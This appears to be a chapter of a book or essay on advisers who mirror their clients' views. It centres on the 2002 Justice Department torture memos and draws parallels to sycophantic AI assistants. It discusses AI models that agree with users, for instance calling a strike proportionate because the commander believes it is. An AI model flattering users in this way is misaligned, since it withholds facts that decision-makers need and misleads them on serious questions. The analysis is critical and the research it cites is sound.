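In April 2002, after the capture of Abu Zubaydah, the CIA asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) what the federal law against torture allowed. The CIA described Abu Zubaydah as a very senior member of al-Qaeda. OLC's opinions bind the whole executive branch, and many never come before a court.

John Yoo, a deputy head of the office, did most of the drafting with a junior colleague. Jay Bybee, the head, signed two memos on 1 August. One interpreted the law in general for the White House. It concluded that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, "such as death or organ failure". It added that enforcing the law against interrogators acting under the president's war powers might be unconstitutional, and that necessity or self-defence could justify breaking it. The other, which was classified, approved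 ten techniques for use on Zubaydah, including sleep deprivation and waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning.

The *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), by the Justice Department's ethics investigators in the Office of Professional Responsibility, reconstructs how the advice developed. On 13 July 2002, the CIA's acting general counsel, John Rizzo, asked the department either to approve the techniques or to promise in advance not to prosecute. The head of its criminal division refused to promise this. On 15 July, Yoo still planned a footnote saying that the memo did not address possible defences or the president's powers. After he met the White House counsel the next day, he and his colleague began writing full sections on both. The meeting participants whom the investigators interviewed could not recall what they had discussed.

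Yoo and Bybee said that nobody had pressed them for a particular answer. Rizzo told the investigators he had never doubted that Yoo would approve waterboarding. In 2003, he wrote to a colleague that OLC had shown "an ingenious ability to interpret over, under and around Geneva".

The classified memo also contains a clear case of belief mirroring. Waterboarding could count as torture if it caused prolonged mental harm, which is a question of fact. OLC answered it by telling the CIA that "you do not anticipate" such harm, based on the agency's own research into a programme that exposed American troops to similar methods in training. A week earlier, the CIA had warned OLC that results from volunteers might not hold for a man who believed this treatment was his future, but OLC left that warning out of the memo.

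Yoo had also advised Rizzo that interrogators would lack the intent required for the crime if they believed in good faith that they would cause no prolonged harm. Consulting experts, he said, could help show good faith. So the CIA supplied the belief, OLC repeated it in a binding opinion, and the opinion then helped show that the belief was sincere.

### Withdrawing the reasoning but not the permission

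The general memo leaked in June 2004. Jack Goldsmith, who had succeeded Bybee, withdrew it, and on 30 December the office published a replacement by its new acting head, Daniel Levin. He left out the sections on presidential power and defences. He thought the old memo's account of intent was "ridiculous", because it suggested that someone who hit a prisoner with a hammer to make him talk would not be breaking the law.

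In May 2005, another OLC lawyer, Steven Bradbury, replaced the classified memo with an opinion that reached the same conclusion about the techniques. In January 2009, President Obama barred officials from relying on any of the department's interrogation advice from the previous administration. That April he released four of the memos and said CIA interrogators who had used waterboarding would not face prosecution, as PBS News Hour's *Memos Shed New Light on CIA Interrogation Tactics* (2009) reported. His assurance covered those who had relied on the advice in good faith.

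### Misconduct or poor judgment?

The ethics investigators concluded in July 2009 that Yoo had committed intentional misconduct and that Bybee had acted recklessly. They found that the lawyers knew which result the client wanted and wrote the memos to support it. For example, the general memo claimed that "leading scholarly commentators" thought self-defence could justify torturing a prisoner who had helped to plan an attack. Its only support was an article by one person. When Bybee questioned the plural in a later draft, Yoo added a second article, which did not support the claim.

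A reader could also have detected the slant without knowing anything about Yoo's motives. Threatening a prisoner with "imminent" death can be torture, and the memo defined "imminent" narrowly there, so that only a threat of almost immediate death would count. In its discussion of self-defence, where a broad definition helped interrogators, an attack could be imminent even if it was a week away. The definition changed to suit the client, much as a mirroring assistant's answer changes in a paired test.

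David Margolis, a senior career official, had the final say. He rejected the finding in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (Margolis, 2010), because under the investigators' own rules misconduct required the breach of a "known, unambiguous" obligation. The investigators had relied on a duty to give "thorough, objective, and candid" advice, which they drew partly from two statements of good practice that former and serving OLC lawyers wrote only after the 2002 memos. Margolis found that Yoo and Bybee had shown "poor judgment" by overstating their certainty and neglecting the arguments on the other side. He did not refer them to the state bars, which can discipline lawyers.

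The lawyers' professional rules in Washington, D.C., did require them to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". But the investigators admitted that earlier cases gave little guidance on how to apply this rule. In their first drafts, they began by asking whether the lawyer knew what the client wanted. Yoo and Bybee replied that lawyers almost always know, and Margolis agreed that knowing this could not be the test. Levin similarly said that the office's lawyers always look for a lawful way to do what the client wants. Clients are entitled to this kind of goal mirroring, so the offence, if there was one, was letting the client's goal change the account of the law.

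Margolis called Yoo's intent "a close question", but he doubted that Yoo had been trying to please anyone. A former colleague had told the investigators that Yoo sincerely believed in broad presidential power and would have refused to write an opinion that conflicted with that belief. Margolis feared that "loyalty to his own ideology and convictions" had clouded Yoo's view of his duty to his client.

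If that is right, Yoo was not a mirroring adviser, because he would have given the same advice to a president who hoped for a stricter answer. Yet his agreement was weak evidence that the CIA's plan was lawful, since an adviser who always favours presidential power will approve such a plan whether or not the law allows it. By Goldman's measure, he was as uninformative as a blind follower. A decision-maker who can choose among advisers with fixed opinions can therefore get the effect of mirroring without influencing any of them. An agency could do the same by trying several AI models and buying the one whose answers its staff liked.

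### When advice becomes a defence

Goldsmith later described OLC's power to interpret criminal law as the power to grant "what is effectively an advance pardon". Congress wrote part of that protection into law in the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. The Act gives a defence to officials who took part in interrogating suspected foreign terrorists, if the government had authorised the practices and determined them to be lawful at the time. The defence applies only if the official did not know the practices were unlawful and "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice "should be an important factor, among others". A 2006 law extended the defence back to September 2001.

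The statute concerns the state of mind of the person who received the advice. It doesn't expressly require the adviser to be independent, although the words "among others" would let a court consider this. An interrogator in the field who knew only that the Justice Department had approved a technique has a fair claim to the defence. An official who asked for the approval, supplied its factual basis and knew that the lawyer would agree has a weaker claim. As with the mistakes of fact discussed in connection with the Kabul strike, the defence depends mostly on whether the person's belief was sincere, and people believe more sincerely when an adviser agrees with them.

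American tax law is stricter. Someone who underpays tax can avoid certain penalties by showing that she reasonably relied on professional advice. In *Neonatology Associates* (2000), the US Tax Court rejected this defence from medical practices that had relied on people selling them an insurance scheme. It held that a taxpayer must show three things, which the table applies to the officer who asked her AI assistant whether a building was clear. No court has extended the test to military software, but it shows what a serious rule on reliance would require.

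| What the taxpayer must show | How the officer would fare |
|---|---|
| The adviser was competent enough to justify relying on it | Well, if someone had tested the assistant on such questions, including leading ones |
| She gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information | Well, because the assistant had access to the report about the family |
| She relied in good faith on the *adviser's* judgment | Badly, because the judgment was her own |

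Courts also refuse the defence when the adviser had a conflict of interest that the taxpayer knew or should have known about. In *106 Ltd.* (2011), the Tax Court rejected reliance on advisers who had helped promote the tax shelter they were advising on. Courts distrust such advisers because they profit from saying yes. A vendor that trains its assistant to keep users satisfied has a similar but weaker interest, since it earns nothing extra from any particular answer.

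A Treasury regulation comes closer to addressing mirroring. Advice does not protect a taxpayer if it unreasonably relies on the taxpayer's own "representations, statements, findings, or agreements." A lawyer cannot assume that a deal had a business purpose because the client says so, and then conclude that the deal was lawful. The classified memo's treatment of mental harm might well have failed such a test. It is odd that a person claiming a deduction faces a more explicit rule against relying on advice that repeats her own assertions than an official seeking approval for waterboarding did.

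### Why subordinates agree

Conflicts of interest explain some agreeable advice, but an adviser may also agree because of how his superior judges his work. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a firm that has no objective measure of a worker's performance and must rely on a supervisor's impression. *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and asks an employee to investigate it. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, the only way she can reward careful work is to pay him more the closer his figure comes to hers.

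This works as long as he doesn't know her estimate, because the truth is then his best guide to it. Suppose an analyst's evidence suggests ten people are in a building, but he hears that his commander thinks it is empty. If he considers his evidence and the rumour equally good guides to her figure, his best guess at it is five, so he reports five. He doesn't need to like or fear her to do this, because he is maximising the score she set up to make him work hard.

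Prendergast shows that firms may do better to give up such incentive pay in order to keep their workers honest. The desire to conform also leads to more centralised decisions, since there is less point in delegating to people who report the boss's own opinion.

Training a language model on users' ratings creates a similar problem. A user who can't check an answer can only rate it by how well it fits her existing views, which her prompt usually reveals. The yes-man model suggests that she should conceal her opinion until she has the advice, which worked for the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. Overcoming Bias objects that most real bosses of yes-men make their views known, possibly because their own bosses will judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them. A manager who must justify her decisions to an auditor has the same reason to prefer an assistant that agrees.

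Prendergast's problem arises because nobody learns the truth. Axelrod and Page, game theorists at the University of Michigan, showed in 2026 that learning the outcome may not solve it. In their model, the leader rewards good advice and punishes bad advice by equal amounts. A "rational sycophant" still supports an action that he expects to do more harm than good on average if it usually succeeds but occasionally fails very badly.

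For example, suppose a type of raid gains 1 unit of benefit 90% of the time and loses 20 units the other 10%. On average, each raid loses 1.1 units (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20). An adviser who earns one point when a raid he supported succeeds, and loses one when it fails, gains an average of 0.8 points per raid, so he will support every raid. After five raids, there is a 59% chance that none has failed, which would give the leader good reason to think the adviser wise.

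According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), Axelrod and Page cite the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and the Vietnam War among the failures that such incentives may help explain. They recommend judging advisers on the depth and coherence of their reasoning instead of on results, and requiring leaders to consider the worst case. Leaders may find it hard to set results aside, since it is natural to reward someone whose advice worked.

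The adviser in the raid example would support the raid even if the leader had doubts, so a paired test that varied only her apparent opinion would not expose him. A developer could produce the same fault by training a planning assistant on whether past operations had succeeded, without weighing how bad the failures were. Buyers would need to check how the assistant handles rare disasters as well as the user's opinion.

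### Rules that do demand independence

Legislatures can require independence, as the US Congress did for auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of listed companies from also providing them with bookkeeping and several other services, and it requires the lead audit partner to change every five years. A committee of independent directors, not the managers whose accounts are under review, must hire and pay the auditor. The Act also forbids company officers to coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading.

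These rules remove some of the reasons an auditor's conclusion might follow the client's wishes, but they don't try to measure whether it does. The approach is limited because the company still pays for its own audit, but much of it could carry over to AI. Someone other than an assistant's users could choose it, configure it and receive the test results. An agency could also clear an assistant's memory of its user at regular intervals, as a form of rotation.

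Congress has protected military lawyers more directly. In early 2003, the senior lawyers of the armed services objected to legal analysis of interrogation that drew on Yoo's work, but the Pentagon did not adopt their view. A law passed in October 2004 forbids anyone in the Defense Department from interfering with the ability of the services' top lawyers to give service leaders "independent legal advice". It gives the same protection to uniformed lawyers who advise commanders in the field.

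The ban does more to protect independent advice than to protect advisers from removal. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying that he did not want "roadblocks" to the president's orders. Their successors could infer, without being told what to say, that unwelcome advice might get them removed too. That November, NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at the command responsible for American strikes on suspected drug boats had thought the strikes unlawful, and that other officials had overruled him. The law did not require them to follow his independent advice.

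International humanitarian law requires less. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise commanders on the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol. It doesn't mention independence. A commander whose lawyer approves whatever she proposes has an available adviser, so her state could claim to have complied. One could argue that a state must carry out its treaty duties in good faith, and that a lawyer who never says no isn't advising on the law. That interpretation is reasonable, but Article 82 doesn't make independence explicit, as the American statute does.

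The contrast matters for AI because an armed force short of lawyers may be tempted to give its commanders a legal chatbot. The American ban forbids people from interfering with advice from other people. It would not obviously apply to a chatbot that calls a strike proportionate because the commander does, since nobody has interfered with the chatbot's advice.

### Who answers when the software agreed?

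A lawyer who slants an opinion can at least face an ethics inquiry, as Yoo did. Because software can't face such an inquiry, responsibility for its slanted advice has to fall on the user, the organisation that chose the system, the developer, or some combination of them.

The user's share of the responsibility depends largely on how she used the assistant. An officer who withheld the report about the family, or asked for a justification after making up her mind, can no more claim to have relied on advice than a client who dictates her lawyer's opinion. If she asked a neutral question and the assistant guessed her view from her history, she did nothing to cause the mirroring and may have had no way to notice it.

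The organisation decides what system the officer has, what she learns about it and who else sees the decision. The Office of Professional Responsibility also found fault at the organisational level. The department did not circulate the 2002 drafts to its own national security specialists or to the State Department, partly because few people received the necessary clearances. Several senior officials relied on the memos when they should have looked past their "surface complexity". Even fewer people see a private conversation between an officer and her assistant. Her commanders could arrange for someone else to see it, but she probably could not.

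The developer determines how strongly the model tends to agree. Cheng and colleagues trace the harms they found to "seemingly innocuous design and engineering choices". As Simanaitis (2026) reports, they doubt that market forces will correct the problem and call for accountability rules that treat sycophancy as a distinct and currently unregulated harm. He also quotes a reply in *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of training on user feedback. If it is predictable, a developer can hardly claim to be surprised by it. The developer has a better defense if it disclosed the tendency and the customer used the model for something the developer had never validated, as Anthropic said of compiling target lists.

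People's sense of responsibility may not match this division. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six or from only four, two or one, because an AI blocked the rest as unsafe. In the last emergency, every response led to a crash. Participants with only one available response felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

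The number of responses did not significantly affect how responsible people held the developer. The findings on the AI's responsibility are less clear, because the abstract reports no change but the detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one response and six. Faas and colleagues worry that people treated the AI as a moral agent, and that designers might offer a "pseudo-choice" to make overseers still feel responsible. Participants could always reject every response, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

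The AI in this experiment restricted people's choices and did not agree or disagree with them, so the results apply to mirroring only indirectly. If people's sense of responsibility depends on having a choice, users of a mirroring assistant may feel fully responsible, because it leaves every option open. By contrast, people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became less willing to make amends after an AI took their side. An experiment that varied agreement and choice separately could settle whether agreement makes people feel less responsible even when they have a free choice.

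Other people will probably blame the user anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on a system that had left them poorly prepared to take over.

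### Was it the human's decision all along?

Someone could reply that the officer is no scapegoat. The pilots of Flight 447 had to take over from a machine in a crisis, but she had control from beginning to end. On this view, blame is easier to assign with mirroring than with automation. The assistant only repeated the officer's own opinion, so the decision was hers and she alone should answer for it.

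The reply is right about some users. If the officer had firmly decided to strike and consulted the assistant only to have a record on file, its answer did not affect her decision. In that case, holding the developer responsible would give her an excuse she doesn't deserve.

But she may only have been leaning towards the strike. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* found that an agreeable chatbot can make even a perfectly rational user dangerously confident, so she may have been less confident at the start than when she acted. Faas and colleagues note that moral responsibility usually requires knowledge as well as causation. The officer caused the strike, but she did not know a fact that she had asked for and her assistant had.

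The reply also leaves out responsibility for omissions. A tenant who falls asleep with a lit cigarette causes the fire, but we would also blame the landlord and the manufacturer if the landlord had installed a smoke alarm that goes off only when the tenant already suspects a fire. An organisation that provides an assistant as a check has similarly promised that it will warn people of problems they don't already suspect.

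Suppose officers with a mirroring assistant approve 100 mistaken strikes. An independent assistant as accurate as the one in the first section's example would have objected to 80 of them. If the officers had heeded half of those objections, they would have cancelled 40 strikes. The reply holds for the other 60, which would have gone ahead anyway. But nobody could tell which 40 would have been cancelled, because that depends on what each officer would have done after a warning she never received.

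A court that tries one officer at a time will struggle with this, because each can say that a warning would have stopped her. It is easier to hold the organisation responsible for all 40, because it chose the assistant and could have tested it beforehand. The organisation could then try to recover part of the cost from the developer if it had concealed the fault.

The 2002 memos also suggest that blame may be hard to assign. The interrogators could point to the lawyers, who could in turn point to facts supplied by the CIA. When the ethics investigators asked why the classified memo had ignored American prosecutions of Japanese soldiers for water torture after the Second World War, Bybee replied that he had not known about them and would have expected the CIA to tell him, although the CIA had asked his office what the law was.
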